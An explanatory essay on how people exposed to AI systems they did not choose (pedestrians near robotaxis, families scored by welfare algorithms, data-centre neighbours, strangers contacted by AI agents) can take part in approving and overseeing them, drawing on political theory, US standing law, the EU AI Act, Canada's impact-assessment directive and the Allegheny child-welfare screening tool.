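# How people exposed to AI systems they did not choose can take part in approving and overseeing them

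## Who the bystanders are and what a say can consist of

A bystander to an AI system is a person exposed to its effects who neither uses it nor agreed to the exposure. Examples include a pedestrian crossing in front of a robotaxi (a taxi driven by software), a family whose welfare office uses an algorithm to score households for risk, and someone living next to a data centre, which houses the computers that AI systems run on. A newer example is a stranger who gets an email or phone call from an AI agent, a program that acts by itself on somebody else's instructions.

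Bystanders differ from users, who operate a system, from customers, who pay for it, and from data subjects, the term in European data protection law for people whose personal data somebody processes. In the welfare case, the caseworker is the user and the agency is the customer. The family is a data subject because the score is based on its records, but rights over those records may not cover whether the office should score families at all, which is probably what the family cares about most. The data centre's neighbour may have no data in the machines but is quite likely a customer of the same electricity company. "Bystander" describes a person's relation to one system at one time, and the pedestrian may ride in robotaxis on other days.

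Policy documents already recognise such people, but AI practitioners rarely involve them. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) notes that the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems separates users from stakeholders whom a system affects directly or indirectly. In the survey of AI practitioners in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), 32% said that their system affected people who do not use it, and 11% had involved any of them. Similarly, 28% said that their system affected the general public, and 4% had involved them. By contrast, 58% had involved typical end users. Expecting an effect on a group made no significant difference to whether practitioners involved it.

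### Why asking each person does not work

The obvious remedy is to ask people first, as doctors do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes how, over the twentieth century, informed consent replaced the older norm of trusting the doctor's judgement. Informed consent works in the clinic because a patient who refuses stops only their own procedure.

There is a decent case for extending the rules of medical research to AI tested in public places. Mollen (2024), in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, points out that a university team experimenting on people has to meet research-ethics standards, while a company testing self-driving cars on public roads, or a police force trying out crime prediction in a neighbourhood, often does not. He finds no difference between these activities that would justify holding them to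 different standards. That seems right, but extending the protections becomes difficult if they include individual consent.

A city cannot keep robotaxis away from one pedestrian who objects while letting them run for everybody else on the same street. If the city needed every pedestrian's agreement, a single refusal would stop the cars for everyone, including a blind neighbour who has been waiting for the service. It would also be impossible to list everyone who must be asked, since the list would have to include people who will walk down that street next year. Continuing to walk there doesn't count as agreement either, because the only way to refuse is to stay at home.

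Consent also comes late. People are asked to say yes or no to a finished proposal, when they might more usefully suggest a different route, a lower speed or another site. In *Autonomous Vehicles*, the British walking charity Living Streets asks for a condition on operators, who would have to show, location by location, that their cars can mix safely with everyone on the street before the cars go there. This protects pedestrians who never heard of the scheme as well as those who objected.

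These are all arguments against asking each person for consent. Consent is different when a community gives or refuses it as a whole, through its own recognised way of making decisions.

### Whose interests count

If bystanders cannot each have a veto, a well-known alternative in political philosophy is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone a decision affects should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in Justinian's code of Roman law that what touches all must have the approval of all. Many credit its modern form to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who in 1970 thought it very likely the best general principle of inclusion available but immediately began to worry about it. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people in his country should vote in US elections because of what those elections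 did to it.

In a 2007 article the philosopher Robert Goodin turned this worry into an argument, which *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz 2015) sets out step by step. In a version about a data centre, a council can approve one on the north side of town or refuse it, in which case the developer will build on the south side. If "affected" means only the people whose situation the decision actually changes, nobody can know whether the northerners or the southerners should have taken part until the council has decided. That is absurd, since both groups had something at stake all along, so the principle has to cover everyone whom any of the options could affect. But the same money could go to any number of other uses, each affecting other people, so the group keeps growing. Goodin accepted that, in principle, nearly every person alive should have a vote on "virtually everything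 virtually everywhere in the world". Since that is unworkable, he proposed looking for the practical arrangement that comes closest.

Lagerspetz doubts that "closest" means anything here. If the whole world cannot vote on the data centre, the nation is not necessarily the next best group to do so, because the reasons against a world vote may also be reasons against a national one. People liked the principle because they hoped it would settle who gets a say in a decision, but on Goodin's reading it sets no limit.

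Goodin and Lagerspetz also disagree about whether letting too many people vote does harm. Suppose a decision affects a thousand voters and leaves another million unaffected. Goodin thought the million would do no harm because, with no stake in the outcome, they would vote randomly and cancel each other out. Lagerspetz replies that people often vote out of prejudice or trivial interests, so the million could decide the outcome for the thousand. Lagerspetz's argument is stronger, and the problem also arises with AI. Young (2025), in *Participatory AI?*, describes projects that consult a representative sample of the general public about AI, and warns that they may dilute the concerns of the people a system hits hardest. A city-wide poll on robotaxis is useful, but it mostly collects the views of people with little at stake.

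A rival principle would give the vote to everyone whom the law binds. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties even in its best version and suggest folding it into the all-affected principle. It would do little for bystanders anyway, since a company choosing where to send its cars is not making law. Geography helps more, though only sometimes. Goodin, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, argues that living near each other was only ever a stand-in for what matters, which is how often, how widely, how deeply and how certainly people's lives interact. Proximity is still a good stand-in when the issue is a data centre's noise and water use, but it is useless for an AI agent whose owner may live on another continent.

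The principle becomes usable if a say can be something other than an equal vote. Fung and Gray count other kinds of influence, such as speaking at a hearing or a rule that obliges officials to review what their decision will do to people, and they discuss giving people more influence when they have more at stake. Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* takes up the harder question of whether votes themselves should carry different weights. Fung and Gray also describe a modest use of the principle as a tripwire. If a decision harms someone's important interests and that person has no influence over it, something probably needs investigating. Goodin's difficulty remains, because somebody still has to judge which effects are significant enough to count, and there seems to be no formula for deciding this.

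### Six forms of a say

What bystanders can get varies enormously, and "participation" covers all of it. In rough order of power:

1. Notice. Somebody tells bystanders that the system exists or is coming. Nothing else can start without it, but it confers very little. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), which looks at AI policy in North Carolina, makes the point that a government can publish an inventory of its AI and even accept a duty to give notice while no affected person gains a right to invoke.
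2. Comment. A public comment is a statement that anyone may submit to a decision-maker, without the rights of a party. In the case of data centres, the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), in *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), reports that communities often go through a consultation and rarely come away feeling that anyone listened.
3. A reasoned reply. The decision-maker has to answer the substance of what people said and give reasons. Standing begins here: a recognised right to a hearing before a court or agency, which then has a duty to deal with what the person says. The answer can still be no, but written reasons give a court something to examine.
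4. Party rights. A party, or intervenor, in a formal proceeding may see the evidence, give testimony, question witnesses and appeal. A commenter can say that robotaxis seem dangerous. A party can ask for the crash records and put questions to the engineer who compiled them.
5. Consent or veto. The project cannot go ahead without the group's agreement. Even an unused veto gives the group something to bargain with. IHRB recommends community benefit agreements, contracts in which a developer makes enforceable promises on things like local jobs and environmental protection, and concedes that they depend heavily on a community's bargaining power.
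6. The power to reopen an approval. Bystanders can make the decision-maker look again after the system is running, and change or withdraw its permission.

Ranking the last one above a veto is debatable. It ranks highest because a veto can't be used after approval, and an AI system can change with every software update. But if the same officials can reopen the file, glance at it and confirm their earlier decision, most people would rather have the veto.

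Strangers whom AI agents contact often do not even get notice. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found effects on third parties plainly visible in 30 of the artifacts it examined, but the people affected seldom got notice, standing, an identifier for the action or any way to challenge it. The person who needs a remedy is often not the one who gave the agent permission.

### Arnstein's ladder

The idea of ranking participation by power comes from Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US housing department on Model Cities, a federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods. *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) describes eight rungs. On the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, officials try to "educate" or "cure" the participants. She called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism, because people may speak and may get a few seats on a board, but officials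 still make the decisions. Citizens hold real power on the top three, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

On Arnstein's ladder, notice corresponds to informing and comment to consultation. Arnstein gives an example of how bad consultation can be, a New Haven meeting where officials asked 300 residents to raise their hands for or against a health clinic and offered this as participation in planning. A veto belongs around delegated power. Party rights fit the ladder badly because Arnstein ranked people by their share in the decision, and a party to a proceeding has none. Party rights would therefore count as tokenism, which seems too low, since an agency that ignores a party's evidence may lose on appeal. The ladder also has no rung for reopening a decision, although Arnstein quotes an evaluation which found that planners had given little or no thought to citizens'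 influence once a programme was under way.

Her cases are still instructive. Only about fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities shared significant power with residents, and in all but one of those, angry residents forced the city to do so. In Philadelphia, residents threatened to protest against the city's application for funds and rewrote its section on participation. They won five of eleven seats on the policy committee, a veto over plans before they went to the city council, and more than $20,000 a month, part of which paid for their own planners and organisers.

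Denver is a counterexample, because plain consultation there produced a changed outcome, meaning a refusal, redesign, condition or measured fall in harm that would not have happened without the participation. Planners thought residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. Residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. Arnstein chose her cases to make an argument, so they show what can happen but are weaker evidence of how often it does. She also acknowledged that her ladder was a simplification and that in real life there might be 150 rungs.

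Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) apply the ladder to AI in *The Right to AI* and judge that ordinary practice reaches informing or consultation at best. In the lowest of their own four tiers, people are consumers who get an optional survey or a feedback form. Bystanders usually lack even that, since companies send feedback forms to their customers.

### People with a murkier connection to AI

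*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) studies people whose position is fairly close to the bystander's. It defines secondary stakeholders as people who influence AI systems broadly but have no direct contract with one, and it draws on interviews with three researchers, three developers, three activists and three data workers. It describes a ladder with three rungs: informedness (knowing enough to decide), consent (being free to agree or refuse) and agency (being able to shape the result). Each rung requires the ones below it.

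In the interviews, Sabrina, a volunteer moderator, knew that her platform's content was used to train language models, but she could only accept this or leave the community. Fiona, a paid moderator, took the job after seeing samples and hearing that it might be slightly challenging. She then had to watch gruesome videos of the war in her home country, with no way to withdraw. Her case is a good argument for a power to reopen an agreement, since the work no longer matched what she had agreed to.

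None of the study's twelve participants was included as someone merely exposed to AI, and the study classes parents affected by child-welfare algorithms as primary stakeholders, so it applies to bystanders only by analogy. The strict order of the rungs is also a problem, because if agency requires consent, bystanders who cannot consent individually can never have agency. Yet a resident who never agreed to a power plant can oppose it as a party to the proceedings and win conditions on it. For bystanders, it makes more sense to treat information as a prerequisite for everything else and consent as one of several sources of power.

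### Three models that predate AI

Before an agency approves a permit or project, an environmental justice review checks whether the approval would add to the burdens of communities that already carry heavy ones. The review draws on an impact assessment, a written study of likely effects made before the decision, and can lead to permit conditions, which are binding requirements attached to the approval. Because it identifies affected people by where they live, it suits a data centre's neighbours much better than a stranger who receives an email from an AI agent.

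Free, prior and informed consent is the standard that measures affecting Indigenous peoples need their agreement, given without pressure, in advance and with full information. Each people decides through its own institutions, which avoids the problem of giving every individual a veto. The law may require a government only to consult a people, meaning to hear and accommodate its concerns, which can fall short of requiring its consent.

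Public utility commissions, the US state bodies that regulate electricity companies and their rates, let outside groups join their cases as parties. Some states offer intervenor compensation, which covers these groups' costs, usually out of customers' bills. Many also have a consumer advocate, a public office that represents customers. AI comes into these cases through data centres, because someone has to pay for the power lines and generators they need.

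## Working out who is affected and which decision they can reach

Anyone who wants to give bystanders a say has to work out who the bystanders are and which decision is still open before choosing a procedure. Organisers often hold a hearing first and treat whoever attends as the affected group, which leaves out people who have never heard of the system.

### Drawing the circle

A workable method is to check separately who is affected by the system through physical exposure, data, cost and legal effect. Everyone identified by at least one check is included, because each check on its own would leave some of them out.

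The physical test starts with a map. For robotaxis, it should cover the service area and the streets the cars use between trips. For a data centre, it should show how far the noise and the exhaust from backup generators carry, and where the cooling water comes from. Planning law requires notice over a much smaller area. *Who Participates in Local Government?* (Einstein, Palmer and Glick, 2019) explains that Massachusetts towns mail notice of a zoning hearing to the owners of adjoining land, owners directly across the street, and owners of the next plots out if they are within 300 feet. The letter goes to the landlord, so a tenant next door does not receive one. A map of where the equipment stands also misses people whom software affects from a distance. *Developing a Framework for Collective Data Rights* (Tennison, 2024) gives the example of navigation apps that send cars and lorries through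 residential streets, exposing people who may never have opened the app to pollution and danger.

The data test is the easiest to apply, since whoever runs the system can usually list the people whose records it uses, but it can miss nearly everyone affected. Tennison's organisation, Connected by Data, commissioned a law firm to analyse three British scenarios in which the people affected were not data subjects. In one, a police force uses old crime records to decide where to patrol, and officers stop and search more people in neighbourhoods they already police heavily. In another, a train company uses historical data to set surge prices. A teenager the police search or a passenger who pays more may have no record in the data used.

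Under the cost test, the people affected are those who pay, which for a data centre can include every customer of the electricity company. Its weakness is that the cost per person may be tiny, and few people will give up an afternoon over a few dollars a year on a bill. Tennison takes the idea of a threshold problem from the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, in which each individual's harm is too small to act on although the total is large.

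The legal-effect test covers people who receive a decision, such as the refusal of a benefit, but not people who never got as far as a decision. If a CV-screening program discriminates against women, each woman it rejects is harmed individually, but Smuha also counts a collective harm to women as a group, including those who did not apply.

Together, the four tests usually identify a large group, and someone then has to decide who in it is most affected. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* (Kaminski and Malgieri, 2025) cites a US appeals court that considered Baltimore's aerial surveillance and observed that mass surveillance touches everyone, but "its hand is heaviest in communities already disadvantaged". Environmental justice reviews use demographic thresholds to identify the most affected people. An Indigenous people within the group speaks through its own representative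 institutions.

Kaminski and Malgieri find that a growing number of laws call for consulting affected groups, but that many of the provisions are vague and lack practical procedures. It is therefore worth publishing the list of affected groups, with a reason for each group left out, so that outsiders can challenge it.

### Finding the decision

The next step is to match each group to a decision that can still change. The table shows typical US arrangements, which vary considerably between states.

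| Deployment | Who decides | When the choice is in practice closed | What an outsider may file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars on public roads | A state motor vehicle or transport agency; some states ask for little beyond ordinary registration and insurance | When the agency grants the first permit, since later expansions often get a lighter review | A comment or protest, where the agency accepts them; a complaint afterwards |
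| AI that a public body buys | The buying agency, sometimes with a vote by elected members | When staff write the specification, and at the latest when the agency signs | A comment at a public meeting; a request for records. Formal bid protests are generally for competing suppliers |
| Land use, such as a data centre site | A local planning or zoning board, or the council if the land needs rezoning | Before any hearing, if the zoning code already allows the project; otherwise at the board's vote | Testimony at the hearing; a court appeal, usually only for close neighbours |
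| Air permit, such as for backup generators | A state or local air agency | Often when the agency and the applicant have agreed a draft | Written comments on the draft; a request for a hearing; an appeal |
| Electricity contract or rate for a very large customer | The state utility commission, where the contract comes before it at all | Often when the main parties settle, before the commission votes | A comment, or a request to become a party, which has to meet the commission's own test |
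| Private release of a model or agent | The company alone | At release | Nothing beforehand; afterwards a complaint to a regulator or a lawsuit |

In several rows, the decision is made before outsiders have anything they can formally challenge, as in public purchasing. In a discussion reported in Steele's *Connected Conversation*, Lucia Errandonea of the Spanish project ParticipationAI argued that affected groups need to be involved before the tender, while it is still possible to decide that a service doesn't need AI. Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said that more generally it is hard to know where public involvement would count, because companies at several stages, often in different countries, make the decisions that shape an AI system.

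The chance to take part in zoning decisions can also end early. Einstein and colleagues explain that projects the code permits "by right" get no hearing, so a data centre on land already zoned for it may never come before a board. When there is a hearing in Massachusetts, the first newspaper notice must appear at least fourteen days before it, so residents may have only two weeks to find an engineer.

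One deployment can fall under several rows. A data centre may need a site, an air permit and a power contract, so its neighbours have three chances to be heard. None of those proceedings normally deals with what the computers inside will do, and a zoning board will probably consider concerns about the AI itself outside its remit.

### Getting into a US federal court

A bystander who loses before an agency, or who never had an agency to go to, may think of suing. Federal courts hear only people with standing, which in this setting means a personal stake in the dispute. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) gives the standard three requirements:

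1. Injury. The plaintiff has suffered, or is about to suffer, a harm that is concrete and affects them personally.
2. Causation. The harm traces to the conduct they complain of, and not to the independent choices of somebody outside the case.
3. Redress. A ruling in their favour is likely to put it right.

In *Lujan*, conservation groups challenged a rule that freed US agencies from consulting on endangered species when they funded projects abroad. Two members swore that they had visited habitats in Egypt and Sri Lanka and meant to go back, but neither had set a date. The Court held that "some day" intentions did not amount to an imminent injury. By the same reasoning, a person who walks a robotaxi route to work every morning is in a much better position to show imminent injury than someone who might visit the city next year.

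Under the same opinion, standing is ordinarily easy to establish when the government acts on the plaintiff directly. It is "substantially more difficult" to establish when the plaintiff complains that the government unlawfully regulated, or failed to regulate, someone else, because the harm then depends on how that other party responds. Bystanders are nearly always in this second position. A pedestrian who challenges a robotaxi permit has to show that the company's cars endanger them and that the company would behave differently if a court struck down the permit.

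The U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) made the injury requirement stricter, in a case that looks a lot like an AI case. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, sold a service that compared only consumers' first and last names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. A car salesman refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because he was on a "terrorist list". Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files. TransUnion had sent the reports of 1,853 of them to other businesses, and the Court held that these people had suffered a harm much like defamation. The other 6,332 had the same misleading alert, but TransUnion had not sent their reports to other businesses during the period in question. By five votes to four, the Court held that they had no standing to claim damages.

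Suppose a welfare office's algorithm wrongly flags a thousand families for fraud and caseworkers investigate a hundred of them. After *TransUnion*, the other nine hundred would struggle to claim damages in federal court, though their files contain the same error. Even the hundred might have trouble proving causation if the office says that caseworkers made their own decisions.

A plaintiff who faces only a probable harm has a slightly better chance when seeking a court order to stop something than when seeking damages. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that a risk of future harm can support such an order if it is imminent and substantial enough, but found that the risk alone did not support damages. If a software fault makes every pedestrian in a city very slightly more likely to be hit, the risk to any one of them is probably neither imminent nor substantial, even if several extra deaths a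 year are close to certain. A claim over a spread-out harm therefore fails because each person's risk is small, almost regardless of the total harm.

Congress cannot easily fix this with a statute. *TransUnion* gives the example of a factory that pollutes land in Maine. Even if Congress let anybody sue over it, the landowner could go ahead but a stranger in Hawaii could not. The rule seems sensible for the stranger, but it works much less well for the nine hundred families, who are not strangers to the system. The four dissenting justices would have let the whole class sue.

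The Court does count some intangible harms as concrete, including disclosure of private information and intrusion on seclusion, and for the second it cited a case about unwanted automated text messages. A stranger whom an AI agent keeps calling may therefore find it easier to sue than the pedestrian would. *Lujan* also relaxes the requirements a little where an agency skips a required procedure. In its example, someone living next to a planned dam site can sue over a missing environmental impact statement without proving that the statement would have changed the decision. An organisation can rely on a single member whom the project directly affects, so it should find that member early and record dates and places. These limits bind only federal courts, and state courts and agencies set their own rules, some of them more generous.

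### Complaints and explanations under the EU AI Act

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI systems, any person or organisation with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces it. The complainant does not have to show an injury, so the stranger in Hawaii could file a complaint. But a complainant gets less than a plaintiff would. The authority has to take the complaint into account, but Article 85 does not entitle the complainant to a reasoned answer or a part in any investigation.

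Article 86, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, is stronger and narrower. When an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, the person subject to it can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The system must fall under Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses such as hiring, policing and access to public benefits, but not under its critical infrastructure category. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A family refused a benefit could qualify. Someone who lives near a data centre, or where a program sends more police patrols, has no such decision to ask about.

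The EU amended the Act in July 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026) but left Articles 85 and 86 unchanged, and both have applied since 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, and for Annex III systems these now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 depends on a system being high-risk, so it is doubtful that anyone can use it until then. A court might accept that appearing on the Annex III list is enough, but it would be unwise to count on that.

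The Act may cover older systems even later. A high-risk system that is on the market or in service before the new rules start generally falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A family whose welfare office has run the same scoring program since 2025 could wait until then for an explanation under Article 86. Data protection law may entitle them to one sooner if no human had a real part in the decision.

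Article 85 is more useful now because some of the Act's other duties already apply. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026, providers of systems designed to interact with people have had to tell those people that they are dealing with an AI. Someone called by an undeclared AI agent therefore now has grounds to complain. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned AI systems that make sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The people in such images are clearly bystanders.

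The complaint needs an authority to receive it. Member states were supposed to name their authorities by August 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) found that by summer 2026 only a limited number, including Ireland and Italy, had told the European Commission whom to contact.

### Who turns up

Even when a decision is open and outsiders may speak, those who speak are an unrepresentative sample. The best evidence comes from Einstein and colleagues, who read the minutes of planning and zoning board meetings in 97 cities and towns around Boston from 2015 to 2017. They recorded all 3,123 people who spoke about a proposal for more than one home and matched 2,580 of them to the state's voter file.

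The speakers were almost 59 years old on average, compared with 51 for other registered voters, and had been registered at the same address for about 17 years, compared with 12 for the others. Women made up 43% of speakers and 51% of voters. Speakers had voted in half of the elections on file, nearly twice the rate of other voters. In the town of Arlington, where the researchers also checked property records, renters were 39% of residents and 22% of speakers.

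Commenters differed from the public more in their views than in their ages. About 63% of comments opposed the housing and under 15% supported it, whereas in a 2010 referendum, 56% of voters across the same places voted to keep a state law that helps developers build affordable housing. The comparison is loose, because people can sincerely support a housing law and still object to a building next door. Among those who spoke, neither age nor sex predicted outright opposition, so finding younger speakers would not alone have changed the balance. The researchers' explanation is that a new building's drawbacks fall on a few people nearby, while its benefits are spread thinly over many, some of whom don't live in the town yet.

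The speakers' comments can also change outcomes. After neighbours objected to a plan to turn a Cambridge warehouse into four homes, the developer came back with three homes and twice the parking per home. In Worcester, a developer cut a scheme from 36 units to 24 and then withdrew it. Einstein and colleagues picked these two cases partly because the minutes were unusually detailed, and they say they can't measure the overall effect of comments.

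The data are also limited to housing in one state with a strong tradition of town meetings. The voter file has no information on race or income. *Doing Public Participation Better* (Lemar, 2024), written for the American Planning Association, nevertheless cites the study for the claim that participants tend to be well-off, which the study could not measure directly.

Einstein and colleagues also compare the speakers with all registered voters, which may be the wrong comparison for bystanders. If a data centre's generators will run beside forty houses, a hearing full of people from those houses is unrepresentative of the town but representative of the people who will breathe the exhaust. Einstein and colleagues accept that it is unclear whether this kind of imbalance is a fault. It is better to compare the speakers with the people inside the circle drawn at the start. If half the homes near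 the site are rented but every speaker owns their home, renters are missing, and the organiser can begin by sending the next notice to occupants as well as owners.

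## Reviewing AI systems that governments buy

Governments have two main ways to involve people in the purchase of AI systems that will be used on them. One is an impact assessment, which the buying agency fills in itself. The other is a surveillance ordinance, a local law that stops the police or another department from acquiring a technology until the elected council has seen a report on it, held a hearing and voted.

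### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete an assessment before they start using software that makes, or helps an official make, an administrative decision about a client, such as whether somebody gets a benefit. The assessment is a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The 2023 version of the secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government has since amended, sets duties that depend on the result.

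1. At the start of design, the department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 75.
2. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the project on one of four levels, from I (little or no impact) to IV (very high). A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points gets 15% off its risk score.
3. The level determines the safeguards. From level II, at least one qualified expert reviews the system, and at level IV at least two. From level III, a human must make the final decision. The department's most senior official must approve a level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, must approve a level IV one.
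4. Before launch, the department answers the questions again, to check that they describe the system it actually built, and publishes the final results. It also publishes the expert review or a summary of it.
5. The department updates the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes.

Officials have to consult their own lawyers but not the people the software will assess. Four of the mitigation questions cover whom the department consulted, at what stage, whether anyone raised concerns and how it will deal with them. Together they are worth 10 of the 75 mitigation points. Since the discount requires 60 points, a department that consulted nobody can still get it from the other 65.

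The 15% discount can move a project down a risk level. A project with 95 risk points scores 56% and is on level III. The discount lowers its score to about 48%, which is level II, where software may decide without a human and the department's head need not approve. In principle, a department could remove the human from the decision without speaking to any claimants. The instructions also tell staff who don't know the answer to a question to pick the option with the lowest score, so a system looks safer when staff don't know about a risk.

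No score stops a project by itself, though the Treasury Board could refuse to approve a level IV system. Claimants have no hearing before the board, but they or a journalist can compare a public document with what the system does. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* improved this by moving publication to before the launch, although the department has usually paid for the system by then. Because the directive covers only decisions and assessments about a client, it probably doesn't cover software that affects people without assessing any of them individually.

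### The EU's fundamental rights assessment

Article 27 of the EU AI Act imposes the equivalent duty. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Like the Act's other rules for sensitive uses, it applies from 2 December 2027, so any assessment an agency does before then is voluntary.

Before first using a high-risk system, the organisation has to write down how it will use the system, for how long and how often. It must also describe which groups of people the use is likely to affect, what specific harms they face, how humans will oversee the system, and what happens if the harms occur, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to the national market surveillance authority on a standard template. It may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case or on one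 by the system's provider, so the provider may end up writing much of the buyer's assessment.

The most useful part of the EU AI Act's impact assessment for bystanders is the list of affected groups, because it isn't limited to people whose data the system uses. A police force that sends patrols by algorithm should have to list the residents of the neighbourhoods it patrols, but it need not speak to them. Recital 96, in the Act's preamble, states only that organisations "could involve" representatives of affected groups, where appropriate.

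The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment, lets organisations fill parts of the assessment with cross-references to the data protection assessment they already have to write. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, warns that it may become a shortcut that narrows the assessment to data protection. If so, the assessment will miss people with no record in the system, such as a teenager whom police stop because of other people's old crime reports.

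Only some organizations have to publish the findings. Under the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, a public authority files a summary of them in an EU database. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the authority generally may not use a system that is missing from the database. Police and migration authorities file in a section closed to the public and do not include the summary. Banks and insurers do not have to file a summary.

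The organisation notifies the authority but does not need its approval. A public body can still read its own assessment and decide against the system, and there is a reasonable argument that the vendor could not challenge that decision under EU law. It is unclear whether many public bodies will do this. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) interviewed providers, users and experts, and reported that many of those who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess the risks to rights systematically. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the civil society organisation ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, gives public bodies a five-phase method that they could start using now.

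### Who decides what counts as an impact

Both assessments leave a great deal to the judgment of whoever fills in the form. *Assembling Accountability*, from the US research institute Data & Society, compares impact assessments in several fields, including the environmental reviews from which the idea comes. It argues that somebody has to define impacts in a way that allows measurement. In its example, the impact of a hiring program might be that its error rates differ between men and women, while the harm is that an employer unfairly turns somebody down. If the assessor finds equal error rates, the assessment shows no impact, even if the program rejects good applicants of both sexes.

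It also describes what it calls the specification dilemma, in which a system can hurt people either by going wrong or by doing exactly what its buyer ordered. For example, facial recognition can lead to a wrongful arrest when it matches the wrong face, and it can make people afraid to attend a protest even when it works perfectly. An accuracy test would detect the first problem, but fixing that problem would improve the test results even if it made the second one worse.

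The assessor decides which people to include as well as which harms to consider. Data & Society's *Measuring Justice*, field notes from its assessment team, raises concerns about researchers choosing which communities take part, repeatedly asking the same advocacy groups for unpaid help, and appearing to rubber-stamp harmful systems. If professional assessors are unsure whom to include, a procurement officer using a template will probably not do better.

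### Allegheny County's family screening tool

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When someone reports suspected maltreatment to the child-welfare hotline, the software scores the family's risk from records the county already holds. A call screener then decides whether to send an investigator. The families did not ask for the score and generally cannot opt out of it.

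The county did a lot by the ordinary standards of public purchasing. It openly asked for bids in 2014, and it commissioned and published an outside ethics review, an evaluation of how staff were using the tool and an evaluation of its effects. It also reports six public or stakeholder meetings about the project, three of them at an early stage. The ethics reviewers, Dare and Gambrill, argued that if the tool is the most accurate way of predicting which children are in danger, not using it also raises serious ethical problems. Their argument is strong because a screener without the tool also makes mistakes, and nobody publishes those mistakes.

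Stanford researchers' 2019 evaluation of the effects was fairly favourable. The county identified more of the children who needed help without investigating a larger share of calls, and the gap in case-opening rates between Black and white children narrowed. Some of the improvement faded with time, and screeners did not become more consistent with one another.

Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, examined what happened to people's input after they gave it to the county. They analysed 22 documents about public AI systems in Allegheny, Detroit and Oakland, eight of them from Allegheny. For each document, they recorded who speaks, how the text describes what people contributed, how it justifies decisions, where the public appears, and which arguments it omits that people are known to have made elsewhere.

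The county calls community engagement a priority in its published answers to common questions. But the outside "stakeholders" in its own process evaluation are service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge, alongside the department's own staff. Families whose records feed the tool do not appear as participants in any of the documents. According to the record of the meetings, someone asked whether the tool would collect new data on families, and the presenters replied that it used only data the county already had. In separate research by Brown and colleagues in 2019, affected families raised a more basic objection, that poverty was treated as a sign of bad parenting. The county neither accepts nor rejects that objection in any official document.

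Pandey and Saxena call this the legibility trap. An agency can account only for what it has recorded, and it sets the categories for recording before the first meeting. A worry about data security fits a category, but "Don't build this" and "being poor is not neglect" do not, so the agency never has to answer them. On this account, better facilitation or fuller minutes would not help, because staff would still sort what they hear into the same categories.

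The argument is convincing about Allegheny's paperwork but weaker as a general law. Two people interpreted the documents and settled their disagreements by discussion, but did not report how often they had disagreed. They set out to include a document by a community group for each case, but none of the eight documents they list for Allegheny is by such a group, so the evidence of what families wanted comes from academic research. Documents also cannot show whether a parent's comment ever changed a manager's mind. Pandey and Saxena accept that they would be refuted by a single case in which well-designed participation produced real accountability without outside legal authority. They report finding none for AI in the public sector. The Denver residents who got credit institutions instead of consumer education also had no such authority behind them, though their request was much easier to grant.

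The poverty objection was a serious one that the evaluations had not resolved. Cheng and colleagues, in a 2022 analysis that Pandey and Saxena cite, found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in investigation rates, and that call screeners cut it to 9% using their own judgement. This supports the county's decision to leave the choice to a person. It also suggests that families had good reason to ask about the score itself, and the time to ask was before 2014. Mushkani (2026), in *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism*, notes that participation in public-sector AI often comes this late.

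### Putting the purchase to a vote

Under surveillance ordinances, local governments first decide whether to have the system at all, a question that Allegheny's meetings never reached. Many ordinances follow a model that civil liberties groups promote under the name Community Control Over Police Surveillance. According to Pandey and Saxena, 25 US jurisdictions had passed some version by 2021. Typically, the department publishes a report on what the technology does, what it costs and who will see the data. Members of the public then comment at a hearing, and the council votes. If the council approves, the department reports back every year.

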